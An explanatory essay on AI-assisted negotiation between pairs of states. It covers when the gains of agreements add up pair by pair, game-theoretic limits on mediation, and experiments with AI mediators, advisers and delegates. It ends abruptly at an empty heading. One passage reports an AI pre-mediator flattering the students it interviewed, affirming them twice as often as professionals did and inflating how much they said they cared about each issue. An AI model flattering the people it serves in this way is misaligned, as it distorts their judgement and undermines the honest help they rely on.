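# AI-Assisted Negotiation Between Pairs of States: Which Gains Add Up and Which Need Everyone

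## When the gains from agreements add up pair by pair

AI-assisted negotiation is the use of artificial intelligence to help parties reach an agreement. A system may advise one party, propose terms to both, or bargain in a party's place. Governments are natural candidates for this help because they settle much of their business in pairs, including borders, tariffs, tax treaties, and promises to warn each other before missile tests. If AI helped pairs of governments find better terms, the benefits could arrive treaty by treaty, without a worldwide conference. This is still a hypothesis, because no one has yet measured what an AI-assisted agreement between two states is worth. Some agreements also do little good until many states have signed them.

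Suppose two states, A and B, share a lake and disagree over fishing rights. They use an AI system to negotiate quotas and reach a treaty that both prefer to anything their diplomats had managed before. Do A and B still benefit if no other state uses AI to negotiate? And if a third state, C, later negotiates with each of them in the same way, do its treaties only add further gains, or do they also change the value of the first treaty?

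If A and B agree on how to fish a lake and C has no shore on it, their treaty works whatever C does. C's arrival adds two more treaties, one with A and one with B, about other matters. But if the fish are in the open sea and swim on into C's waters, C's boats can take whatever A and B agree to leave. A treaty between A and B may then be just as skilful and still be worth almost nothing until C signs it too.

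The joint gains of an agreement are the total value it creates for its parties, compared with having no agreement. A benefit is pairwise-additive when its total is the sum of what each participating pair gains, and each pair's gain does not depend on what other states do. The lake treaty's benefit is pairwise-additive, unlike the sea treaty's. AI's contribution is the difference between the joint gains with AI and without it. If the diplomats of A and B would have found terms worth 7 units by themselves, and find terms worth 10 with AI, AI contributes 3 units.

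### Mediators, advisers and delegates

The AI can play three different roles in a negotiation, and they differ in who has to consent to them.

An AI adviser recommends moves to one side, which then decides for itself. Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, describes a simple version in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. It suggests that developers start with an app that helps people think through their own negotiating position and, in its early form, communicates only with its user. A foreign ministry could use such a tool without asking anyone or telling the other side.

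An AI mediator serves both sides. In Forethought's design, a trusted third party runs the mediator, and where the stakes are higher, cryptographic security and transparent code replace some of that trust. Each side can give the mediator information that it would never give its opponent. The mediator keeps that information confidential, searches for deals that all parties would view favorably, and proposes them. Neither state can adopt a mediator alone, and both must be willing to confide in it, although no design removes every reason to mislead it.

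An AI delegate negotiates for one side without needing approval for each move. Forethought's version reads the background documents, questions its principal (the person or body it acts for) about preferences, chooses a strategy, and returns with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs. It asks for instructions when something important comes up and it cannot tell what the principal would want. A state can appoint a delegate on its own, but the delegate achieves nothing unless the other side agrees to bargain with it. In Forethought's sketch, both sides have delegates that communicate through a neutral mediator, so the two governments must also agree on a mediator.

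Delegates may also work better with some partners than others. Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a trained system will usually bargain well with counterparts similar to those it encountered in training, and that systems from separate developers may end up with different rules for what counts as an acceptable offer. He was writing about far more powerful systems than a ministry would use now, and he supports his argument with some evidence from human cultures but no tests of AI systems. Still, his argument gives some reason to expect that the same delegate could help a lot in talks with one state and little in talks with another.

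Forethought holds that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist, and that nobody has worked out how to make a system serve its principal's deeper interests instead of pleasing the principal in the moment. It proposes modest pilots, such as negotiating the temperature of the office thermostat, and expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business does. AI advisers seem the most likely to reach foreign ministries early, because they require the least from the other side. Their benefits are hard to classify, since good advice can increase the joint gains or win one side a larger share of the same gains, and only the increase should be counted when adding up gains across pairs.

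### Counting the pairs

Among n participating states there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each state has n−1 possible partners and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Two states make one pair, three make three, four make six and five make ten. If every pair has an agreement worth 10 units, the total gains are 10, 30, 60 and 100 units.

The first two states, A and B, gain 10 units without anyone else. The third state then adds 20 units, the fourth 30 and the fifth 40, because each newcomer can sign with every state already there. The original 10 units are unaffected. If partners split their gains evenly, each existing state gets another 5 units whenever a new one joins, so A and B benefit from newcomers but have no reason to wait for them.

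Real pairs are far from equal. If the total for five states is still 100, but the agreement between A and B accounts for 50 of it and each of the other nine pairs for a little over 5.5, the order in which states join makes a great difference.

| States taking part | Pairs | Total if all pairs are equal | Total if A and B join first | Total if B joins last | Total if nothing works until all five join |
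|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 61 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 60 | 78 | 33 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Which states join can matter more than how many join. A and B alone produce 50 units, while the four states other than B produce 33 from the six agreements among them.

The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse because both totals jump when the last state joins. When B joins last, the total rises from 33 to 100, but the benefit doesn't depend on every state joining, because the agreement between C and D was worth 5.5 units both before and after B joined. In the last column, the early signatories gained nothing until the fifth state joined. In a real case, the way to tell the two apart is to see whether the gains of the pairs that had already signed changed when another state joined.

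The count also depends on the kind of AI system. A mediator helps a pair only if both states accept one, so the formula applies only to the states that do. An adviser can work on every negotiation its government enters. If an adviser on one side were enough to improve a deal, and a second added nothing, then one adopter among five states would improve four agreements, two would improve seven, three would improve nine, and four would improve all ten. The first adopter would therefore add the most and the fifth nothing. With mediators, by contrast, the first state to accept one improves no agreements and the fifth improves four more. Experiments would have to establish whether one adviser is enough.

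### Benefits that need a quorum, or everyone

A threshold benefit is absent or negligible until enough states take part. A weakest-link problem is stricter because the least careful participant determines the outcome for everyone.

Economists worked out these distinctions for public goods, which everyone enjoys if anyone does. In *Why cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by how much cooperation they need. At one end are goods that a single country or a small group can supply. Next are goods that depend on the combined efforts of all, and at the other end are weakest links, which depend on the states that contribute the least.

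Smallpox is Barrett's standard example of a weakest link. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources, he writes that the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and that the disease would still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people around him. Two neighbouring countries that ran a joint vaccination campaign would have saved lives in both. But the largest gain was being able to stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous, and two countries could not have achieved that alone, because vaccination was necessary as long as the disease survived anywhere. A worldwide limit on compute, the processing power used to train AI systems, has the same structure if one developer outside the limit is enough to cause the harm.

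The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, is an example of an agreement with a threshold. According to Jonathan Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book, its trade sanctions against countries that refused to comply took effect once a quorum had signed. Before then, a country lost nothing by staying out. Afterwards, it faced sanctions from a growing number of trading partners, and the cost was heavy by the time most states had signed.

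Climate change does not fit neatly into either category. Efforts add up physically, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions and a tonne that A and B agree not to emit counts as much as any other. But most of the benefit goes to states outside the agreement, so each government would rather that others acted. Barrett adds that if only a few countries cut their emissions, carbon-intensive industry will probably move to the others. This movement of a restricted activity to places the restriction does not cover is called leakage, and it reduces the saving that A and B thought they had made. A climate agreement still does not need every state, since some, such as Monaco and Montenegro, emit too little to matter, as Anomaly points out.

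The categories also differ in what negotiators have to achieve. According to Barrett, it is in each country's interest to contribute to an eradication campaign if all the others do, so negotiators mainly have to convince each government that the rest will keep their word. That assurance is not enough for climate change, because a government that is sure the others will act may be more tempted to leave the work to them. Better terms for any single pair would not change that.

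### Three conditions for exact addition

For the gains of separate agreements to add up exactly, these must hold:

- The value of a deal does not depend on which other deals exist.
- Outsiders, the states that are not party to a deal, neither gain nor lose from it.
- The two parties can check and enforce the deal by themselves.

The economist Ilya Segal (1999) treated the first two in general terms in *Contracting with Externalities*. In his model one party, the principal, offers contracts to several others, the agents, and each agent's payoff may depend on the other agents' contracts as well as its own. The principal is like a large state that signs separate treaties with many smaller ones, but Segal's agents never contract with each other. Five states that all deal with one another form ten pairs, while a principal and four agents form only four.

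One of his examples shows how a deal can lower the value of an earlier one. A supplier sells a raw material to two firms, which make the same product and sell it in the same market. Costs are zero, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. The three do best together when the total quantity is 1/2, which makes the price 1/2 and their combined revenue 0.25. If each firm takes 1/4, each earns 0.125. But once the first firm has bought its 1/4, the supplier and the second firm can gain by raising the second firm's quantity from 1/4 to 3/8. The price then falls to 3/8, the second firm's revenue rises to about 0.141, and the first firm's revenue drops to about 0.094. Combined revenue falls to about 0.234.

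So the supplier and the second firm have found a deal that is better for the two of them but leaves the three worse off as a group. An AI mediator that did its job well for only those two would lead them to it.

Segal shows that the outcome can be efficient if the principal commits publicly to all the contracts at once. Each agent will accept only if it does at least as well as it would by refusing while everyone else signs. The principal therefore keeps the total surplus minus the sum of what the agents could get by refusing. If those refusal payoffs do not depend on other agents' contracts, the principal earns most by making the total surplus as large as possible, so the outcome is efficient. The gains still need not add up contract by contract. In the example, the three parties would reach the full 0.25, but the value of a firm's contract would still depend on what the other firm had bought,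 so nobody could find the total by valuing each contract alone and summing.

When agents' payoffs from refusing do depend on others' contracts, the principal has a second motive: to lower those payoffs, since an agent with a worse alternative will accept worse terms. She therefore signs too many contracts if they harm those who stay out and too few if they help them. Segal proves this for cases in which the total surplus depends only on the total volume of trade and all agents trade in the same increments, and he gives an example where the intuition fails without those assumptions. His model also covers the sale of a nuclear weapon to one of several competing nations, each of which cares a great deal about which of them gets it.

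An effect of this kind on an outsider, good or bad, is a third-party spillover, and even modest harmful spillovers can turn the total gain into a loss. Suppose that each of the ten agreements among the five states is still worth 10 units, but each of the three states outside an agreement loses 4 units because of it. The first pair to sign gains 10 units, and the other three states lose 12 in total. Once all ten pairs have signed, each state has gained 5 units from each of its own four agreements, for a total of 20, and lost 4 units from each of the six agreements between other states, for a total of 24. Every state is worse off than if no one had signed. Yet each pair had good reason to sign, since by refusing it would have given up 10 units without reducing the harm from the other agreements.

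Forethought raises the same concern, warning that tools for confidential coordination could help companies fix prices or a small group plot a coup. Both would be successful agreements for the people making them. Segal notes a similar limit in his notion of efficiency: it counts only the parties to the contracts, so when rival firms merge to raise prices, it leaves out the loss to their customers. *Contractual Chains*, a later paper in economic theory, better fits the case of many states negotiating pair by pair. In its model, the parties cannot all meet as one group, only some pairs can talk, and contracts form between pairs across a network in which externalities are common.

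The remaining condition is that the two states can police the deal without help from others. Strictly, this overlaps with the first condition, because the value of a deal that other states must police depends on what those states do. It deserves separate treatment because AI may help with it in a different way, and because deals vary so much in how much policing they need. Torges distinguishes agreements that enforce themselves from those that need monitoring. When two parties want above all to do the same thing, as when ships must agree on which side to pass, neither gains by breaking the agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by cheating while the other complies, so someone must watch. The lake treaty is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but A and B can still police it alone if each can count the other's boats. The sea treaty would be harder to police, because boats from A and B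 could land much of their catch in C's harbours, where neither government could count it without C's help.

Forethought also has a design for monitoring, in which two organisations would jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would go through the first organisation's confidential records, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report its conclusions to both, along with how satisfied it was that it had seen enough. The first organisation's data would then be deleted from the auditor's servers. This would let some pairs check deals that they cannot check now, and so bring those deals within the third condition. But Forethought lists its six designs roughly in order of how achievable they are at present, with automated negotiation second and confidential monitoring last. If that order is right, AI may for a time help pairs of states find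 bargains they cannot verify.

### Building a tool alone and signing a deal alone

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people can often speed up beneficial applications of AI unilaterally, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may need consensus. The applications they consider beneficial include automated negotiation and systems that verify compliance with treaties.

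Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that it is easier to speed a technology up than to slow it down. Once anyone makes a technical breakthrough, it exists for everyone. Someone who wants to slow a technology down must therefore stop everyone who might develop it, and in a market with large prizes, another developer or investor will often fill any gap. Someone who wants to speed it up can simply start work. The paper adds that speeding things up makes fewer enemies, because people with different priorities can support a useful application, while holding a technology back creates conflict with those who want it.

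The half of the claim about delay applies to states with little change, because a ban is a weakest-link problem that fails if one capable developer ignores it. The half about acceleration applies less well, because it concerns who can build a tool, while the pairwise hypothesis concerns who gains from an agreement. A team in one country can write excellent negotiation software without consulting anybody, but A still cannot sign the lake treaty without B. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that automated negotiation could help AI laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing one another. Such an agreement has to include every serious competitor, however few people built the software.

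Some coordination tools need many users to work well. Another of Forethought's designs is a matchmaking service that would introduce people who could benefit from knowing each other. Forethought expects it to be of limited value while few people use it, so it proposes starting in small niches. A mediator for two governments avoids this problem because it needs only those two users.

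## An AI mediator between two disputants

To add up gains across pairs of states, we need some idea of how much AI contributes to a single negotiation. The closest evidence comes from disputes between individuals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compares an AI mediator with an untrained human mediator and with no mediator in a dispute between a buyer and a seller.

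### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of role-played disputes with participants from more than 75 countries. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a negative review of the other. They have to settle whether the refund is full, partial or none, whether each review stays up, and who apologises.

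In the 2026 experiment, 164 people living in the United States played the seller, and an AI model, GPT-4o, played every buyer. The researchers chose an AI buyer because these disputes tend to collapse when a seller answers anger with anger, and many human buyers never become angry. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator recruited from the same online platform as the sellers joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

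The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each new message, the smaller one rated from one to ten how much the dispute needed an intervention, and any rating above seven prompted the larger one to write to the disputants. The human mediators had nearly the same instructions, which included stepping in if the talk became hostile or reached a deadlock. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue. After eight messages, either side could propose final terms or walk away. Sellers received $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3, but they got no bonus if the dispute ended in a walk-away.

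With the AI mediator, 47.3% of disputes ended in a walk-away, compared with 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator. These differences were not statistically significant (p = .53), so gaps at least this large would appear about half the time even if mediation had no effect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of seven percentage points. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the AI mediator prevented any walk-aways.

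The rates also depend on who plays the buyer. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) found that when people played both sides of the same dispute, 13% of negotiations ended in a walk-away. In its simulations with AI models, the rate ranged from zero to 53%, depending on the model. The high failure rate in the 2026 experiment may have as much to do with GPT-4o as with the dispute.

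The evidence on emotion is firmer. Hale and Gratch used another AI model to rate the emotions in each message from 0 to 1, and combined anger, fear and sadness into one negative score. The sellers' average score fell significantly, from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not change significantly with human mediators, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. The ratings are rough, however. They correlated moderately with human judgements of anger (.58) but hardly at all with judgements of fear (.03) or sadness (.10).

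The joint score, which is the sum of both sides' points with a walk-away counted as zero, is the most important measure for adding up gains. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI's advantage over the human mediators grew as the two sides' priorities diverged, since differing priorities give them more to trade. The advantage in joint score appeared to grow by about 0.37 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of difference in priorities, but this result was marginal (p = .056). The same test was significant for the seller's points (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16).

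The test left out the 59 disputes without a mediator, so it does not show that an AI mediator creates more value than having no mediator. The human mediators were a low standard for comparison, since their disputes failed slightly more often than the unmediated ones. Because a walk-away counts as zero, a higher joint score could come from better deals or from more deals. The experiment gives some reason to think that AI can increase joint gains, but it does not provide a figure for AI's contribution that could be used when adding up gains across states.

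### What trading across issues is worth

Both sides could gain by trading concessions because they cared about different issues. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each one mattered to them. The researchers gave the AI buyer fixed weights taken from the average buyer in the earlier collection.

| Issue | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
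|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for receiving it in full | 38.9 for giving none |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 if it stays up | 30.3 if the buyer withdraws it |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 if the seller withdraws it | 15.7 if it stays up |
| Apology | 13 for receiving one | 15.1 for receiving one |

A partial refund gives each side half of its points for that issue. Neither side loses points by apologising under these rules, so both sides apologise in all the deals below.

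Suppose the buyer and seller agree on a partial refund and leave both reviews up. The buyer scores 28.5 for the partial refund, 14 for keeping their review and 13 for the apology, a total of 55.5. The seller scores about 50.3. If the buyer instead receives a full refund and withdraws their review, while the seller's review stays up, the buyer gains 28.5 points on the refund and loses 14 on the review. The seller loses about 19.5 on the refund and gains 30.3 on the review. Both are better off, and their joint total is about 24% higher.

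| Terms (both sides apologise) | Buyer | Seller | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up | 55.5 | 50.3 | 105.8 |
| Partial refund, both reviews withdrawn | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review withdrawn | 70.0 | 61.1 | 131.1 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn | 86.0 | 45.4 | 131.4 |

The size of the gain depends on what the two would otherwise have agreed. If they would have settled on a partial refund and withdrawn both reviews, the trade adds only about 7% and leaves the seller slightly worse off. A mediator that aimed only for the highest joint total would propose the deal that is worst of the four for the seller, and a seller who saw the table would refuse it.

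The average seller's priorities were fairly close to the buyer's. On the measure of difference that Hale and Gratch used, which runs from 0 (identical priorities) to 1 (no overlap), the two sets of weights in the table score only about 0.08. Individual sellers varied a good deal. One who put all 100 points on removing the buyer's review would score about 0.77, and a full refund in exchange for withdrawing the reviews would then give the seller all 100 points and the buyer 86. The AI mediator's apparent advantage was in disputes closer to that extreme.

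The AI also suggested such trades far more often, at 38% of the points where it could have intervened, compared with 7% for the human mediators. This difference was highly significant. The AI intervened about seven times per dispute and the humans about six, so they differed mainly in the content of their messages. One AI message offered a choice between two packages, each combining a remedy for the buyer with changes to the reviews. A typical human message told both sides that they would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch think the AI's suggestions may explain the higher joint scores, but they have not tested this.

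### When the mediator has to ask

Both kinds of mediator in this experiment were given each side's priorities. A mediator between governments would have to learn them, usually by talking to each side alone.

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) compared an AI system with professional human mediators at this stage, which mediators call pre-mediation. They asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional, each for eight to ten minutes. One part of the AI system talked with the student, a second estimated what the student cared about, a third checked each reply before the student saw it, and a fourth wrote a summary for a human mediator to use later.

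The AI system's estimates of the students' preferences had an average error about a third smaller than the professionals' (0.61 against 0.95). Students in both groups reported similar increases in trust in the mediator and in confidence that the outcome would suit everyone, but the groups were too small to establish that the AI and the professionals were equally good.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. Students who had prepared with the AI rated the issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had prepared with a professional rated them as less important. This makes it harder for a mediator to find trades, because a party that cares more about everything has less it is willing to give up. Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the instructions so that the AI would challenge vague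 answers, and tested the new version with 22 more students. Affirmations fell to 16.8% of messages, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant.

None of the students went on to negotiate, so the study cannot show whether better preparation would have led to better agreements. Comparisons with professional mediators remain rare. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) earlier found that AI models outperformed people at choosing and writing interventions for 50 written disputes, but those people were annotators working from transcripts.

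### Why no mediator can find every deal

A government may have a strong reason to mislead the mediator, unlike a student preparing for a role-play. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that such incentives limit what any bargaining procedure can achieve, however skilled the mediator.

In their model, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range in which the other's value might fall. The ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Both must be willing to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

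Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an object at somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, so a sale would create a gain of 0.2. A mediator asks each of them privately for their value and sets the price halfway between the answers. If both are honest, the price is 0.5 and each gains 0.1. But if the seller claims a value of 0.5, the price rises to 0.55 and the seller gains 0.15. A claim above 0.6 would prevent the sale. The seller does not know this limit, so it exaggerates only moderately, and the buyer understates moderately for the same reason.

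Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a pair of strategies, first worked out by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which neither side can do better given what the other is doing. Each side names two-thirds of its true value, plus 1/4 for the seller or 1/12 for the buyer. In this example the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and the sale falls through. Under these strategies, a sale happens only if the object is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller. No other procedure produces a larger average gain, but it follows from their figures that this one still misses 44% of the worthwhile sales. Since those are the least valuable ones, it captures about 84% of the total gain.

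A confidential mediator can make it safe for both sides to report honestly, but only by giving up some worthwhile deals. It could commit in advance to arranging a sale only when the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, at a price set by a published formula. With the right formula, neither side gains by lying. But if the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.6, the mediator must refuse a sale that it knows would benefit both. If it made exceptions for small gaps, the two sides would come to expect them and start exaggerating again. Better AI would not remove this limit, because it comes from the parties' incentives.

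Confidentiality makes a failed negotiation less harmful. If talks collapse, neither side has learned the other's true limit, so each has less to fear from telling the mediator its own. This protection depends on the platform's design. An AI mediation platform from the American Arbitration Association, which Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes, opens with a non-binding proposal. The parties' comments on it stay private, but each side can see how the other voted, so a party that votes yes reveals that it would accept those terms or something close to them.

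An outsider could remove the limit by paying both sides to be honest. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the payment would have to be at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade.

The theorem also has exceptions. If both sides know that the buyer's lowest possible value for the object is above the seller's highest, any price between those two values will do. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result depends on assuming that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has. If the parties dislike risk strongly enough, they can reach every worthwhile deal.

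The exception most relevant to treaties involves bargaining over more than one thing. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the model to two assets that the parties value differently. They found that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible when each side owns one asset and the two are worth more together. Suppose two countries each own half of a cross-border railway line that is worth more under a single operator. Each country could buy the other's half or sell its own, and the buyer may value completing the line enough to pay more than the seller needs, even after allowing for what each side hides. Efficient trade is also sometimes possible when one side owns both assets and they are worth less together than separately. It is impossible when each side owns one asset and the two are worth less together, or when one side owns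 both and they are worth more together. A package covering several issues can therefore be an exception to the theorem, but only if the issues fit together in the right way and the parties can pay each other to settle the difference.

The limit also matters less if negotiators fall well short of it for other reasons, as the sellers in the jersey dispute did. Walking away earned them nothing, while every deal in the table above would have given the average seller at least 45 points, so secret limits cannot easily explain why more than half of the unmediated disputes failed. Anger and a sense of having been wronged probably explain more of the failures, and a mediator can help with those without solving the problem of honest reporting.

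### A mediator with the power to act

Agreements can fail because the parties hide information or because they break the agreement afterwards. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a kind of mediator that deals with the second problem. It can act for anyone who authorises it, following rules that everyone knows beforehand, but it cannot force anyone to take part. They call a stable outcome that relies on such a mediator a mediated equilibrium.

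The lake treaty between A and B, a Prisoner's Dilemma, shows how it works. Suppose each gains 4 if both limit their catch and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Without a mediator, both overfish, so each gains 1 instead of 4.

Suppose a mediator controls the fishing licences of any state that authorises it. It limits the catch if both states have authorised it, and otherwise lets the state that authorised it overfish. If B has authorised the mediator, A gets 4 by doing the same and at most 1 by staying out. If B stays out, A does as well through the mediator as by overfishing on its own. Authorising the mediator is therefore never the worse choice, and when both states do it, each gets 4.

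This would let a pair of states keep a deal without help from anyone else, which is one of the conditions for gains to add up pair by pair. It requires much more authority than the AI mediators in these experiments had, since they could only write messages. Governments might get part of the way by giving a mediator control of money or documents to release once both sides have complied. A mediator could not save the open-sea treaty unless C authorised it too.

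### From online sellers to states

Much of what made the jersey dispute easy to study would be missing between governments.

The most obvious difference is the stakes. A seller who walked away in anger gave up a bonus of at most $3. A government that reveals how much territory it would concede cannot take that information back if talks fail and the mediator's records leak, so it has far more reason to hold back. But a government with much to lose from a breakdown may be less likely to walk out in anger, leaving an AI mediator fewer failures to prevent. Governments also employ professional negotiators and mediators, whereas the human mediators in the 2026 experiment were novices. Hale and Gratch say that AI mediators would need to be compared with trained mediators before any use in high-stakes professional settings.

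The sellers also decided for themselves, whereas in many countries a treaty needs the approval of a legislature. A trade across issues may hurt some groups at home even when the country as a whole gains. If A gives up some of its fishing quota in exchange for easier visas for its students, its fishing industry will lobby against ratification. A mediator would have to know what A's legislators would accept as well as what its ministry wants. The ministry has a reason to exaggerate how difficult its legislators are, since that may win it better terms.

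Governments may also distrust whoever made the mediator. The sellers learned only afterwards which of the other participants had been AI systems, so the experiment could not test whether people confide in a mediator they know to be an AI. Governments would know, and they would ask which company trained it and under whose laws that company operates. Encryption and open code could reassure them that no one is reading their messages, but would not show that the model weighs both sides' interests fairly. Hale and Gratch warn that language models may favour a Western point of view, and all their participants lived in the United States.

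Even a well-built system would find suspicion hard to avoid. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, a study of how AI could support mediators' work, that parties may act in bad faith and that any decision will go against at least one of the people it affects. A government disappointed by a proposal could blame the system's maker, especially if the maker was based in the other country.

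Distrust of this kind would also reduce the number of pairs that could use a mediator. Suppose three of five states accept only a mediator built by one company, and the other two accept only a rival's. Every state then accepts some mediator, but only four of the ten pairs have one that both states accept.

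## Trading experiments in which some parties use AI, or use weaker AI

The AI mediator in the jersey dispute worked for both the buyer and the seller. AI advisers and delegates work for one side, so a government can adopt one when its neighbours don't, or buy a better one than theirs. This makes it harder to add up gains across pairs, because a deal might improve only if both parties use AI, and an apparent improvement might be money that one party has taken from the other. The closest evidence comes from strangers trading chips and from office workers whose AI agents haggled over their belongings.

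### A chip game with optional AI

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 243 people to trade coloured chips in 81 groups of three. Every player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but the other colours were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew anyone else's values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as four green chips for four red ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, a random draw decided which of them made the trade. A game lasted nine turns, three per player, and players' bonuses depended on how much their chips had risen in value.

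Suppose a red chip is worth 80 cents to A and 20 cents to B, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If A trades four green chips for four of B's red ones, each player gains $1.20. If they swap eight for eight, each gains $2.40. A cautious trade therefore loses part of the possible gain. According to Zhu and colleagues, people playing without AI tend to trade cautiously and to prefer one-for-one swaps that seem fair. The trades also affect the third player, C, because B cannot sell C the red chips it has already sold to A.

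Players could get three kinds of help, all from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI model. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Each group played three games in random order, one with each kind of help. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and they could not see whether the others were using AI.

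Zhu and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain its chips allowed. In an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, 72 groups without AI achieved 0.537. Groups with access to the delegate scored 0.084 higher, an increase of about 16%. The p-value for this comparison alone is .033. But the researchers compared three kinds of help with the earlier groups, and each extra comparison raises the risk of a false positive. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to .10, above the usual .05 threshold. Differences between the players in the two experiments may also explain some of the gap.

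Access to the adviser raised the group's gain by 0.006, and access to the coach raised it by 0.026. Neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero, but this does not show that advice is useless. A standard 95% interval for the adviser's effect runs from a loss of about 0.07 to a gain of about 0.08, just reaching the gain measured for the delegate.

### What people did with the advice

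Because the same model provided all three kinds of help, Zhu and colleagues argue that the difference came from what people did with its suggestions, an effect they call the human filter. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept to their first decision 96% of the time. Players with the adviser consulted it on about 55% of their offers. They sent 71% of its recommendations unchanged, and when they changed one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The delegate's offers went to the other players unedited.

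The filter explains less of the delegate's advantage than this suggests. Accepted trades that began with the adviser were worth 3.20 to the two traders combined, and those that began with the delegate were worth 3.29. There were almost equally many of each (158 and 160). The larger difference was in the trades that people proposed without AI, which were worth 3.11 in the delegate games, compared with 2.68 in the adviser games and 2.75 in the coach games. People also completed more of these unaided trades in the delegate games than in the adviser games. Unaided trades account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total value between the two.

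If the filter matters at all, it matters for governments, because they are likely to want help that leaves them in control. When Zhu and colleagues asked players which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% likewise named the adviser, while 19% named the delegate. A ministry that lets a delegate conclude a bad deal also has to explain who was responsible. Foreign ministries would therefore accept the adviser most easily, but this experiment found no measurable gain from using it.

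Diplomats, however, may have weeks to consider an AI's recommendation. Players had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than ten of them to respond. The filter may also have benefits that the game could not measure. Zhu and colleagues point out that small, equal swaps can signal trustworthiness and build goodwill. Goodwill has little time to make a difference in a nine-turn game between anonymous strangers, but neighbouring states will keep negotiating with each other.

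### Whether the gains need everyone

Players who could have used the delegate to make an offer but never did seem to have done particularly well. Their average gain was 0.218 on the individual version of the scale, 21.6% above the 0.179 of people in the earlier games without AI. Players who did use the delegate averaged 0.201. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates improved the game for everyone by making better offers. If so, a government could benefit from its neighbour's AI without having any of its own.

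The evidence for this is weak, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The p-value for the 21.6% gain was .054, and .16 after correction. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so those who declined it may have been the more skilled traders. The adviser games give this suspicion some support. They had about as many good AI-assisted trades as the delegate games, so players who didn't use the adviser should have benefited too, but they did slightly worse than the people in the earlier games. A player's gain also did not rise measurably with the number of AI-written offers from the other two players.

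The same doubt applies to the unaided trades in the delegate games. A player could delegate on a confusing turn and propose a swap by hand when a good one was obvious. That would raise the average value of the unaided trades even if the delegates had no effect on anyone else.

Zhu and colleagues gave whole groups of three access to the delegate, so their design does not cleanly test partial adoption. About 65% of players used the delegate for at least one offer. If they had decided independently, all three members would have used it in only about a quarter of groups, so most groups were probably mixed. Players in mixed groups who did not use the delegate do not seem to have suffered for it. This counts somewhat against the idea that nothing is gained until everyone uses AI, but players chose whether to use the delegate, and the experiment did not assign them to use it or go without.

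A better test would randomly give AI to none, one, two or all three members of a group. If AI on one side were enough to improve a trade, most of the gain would appear when the first member got it. If both sides needed AI, the gain would appear only when the second and third members got it.

### The cost of being seen as AI

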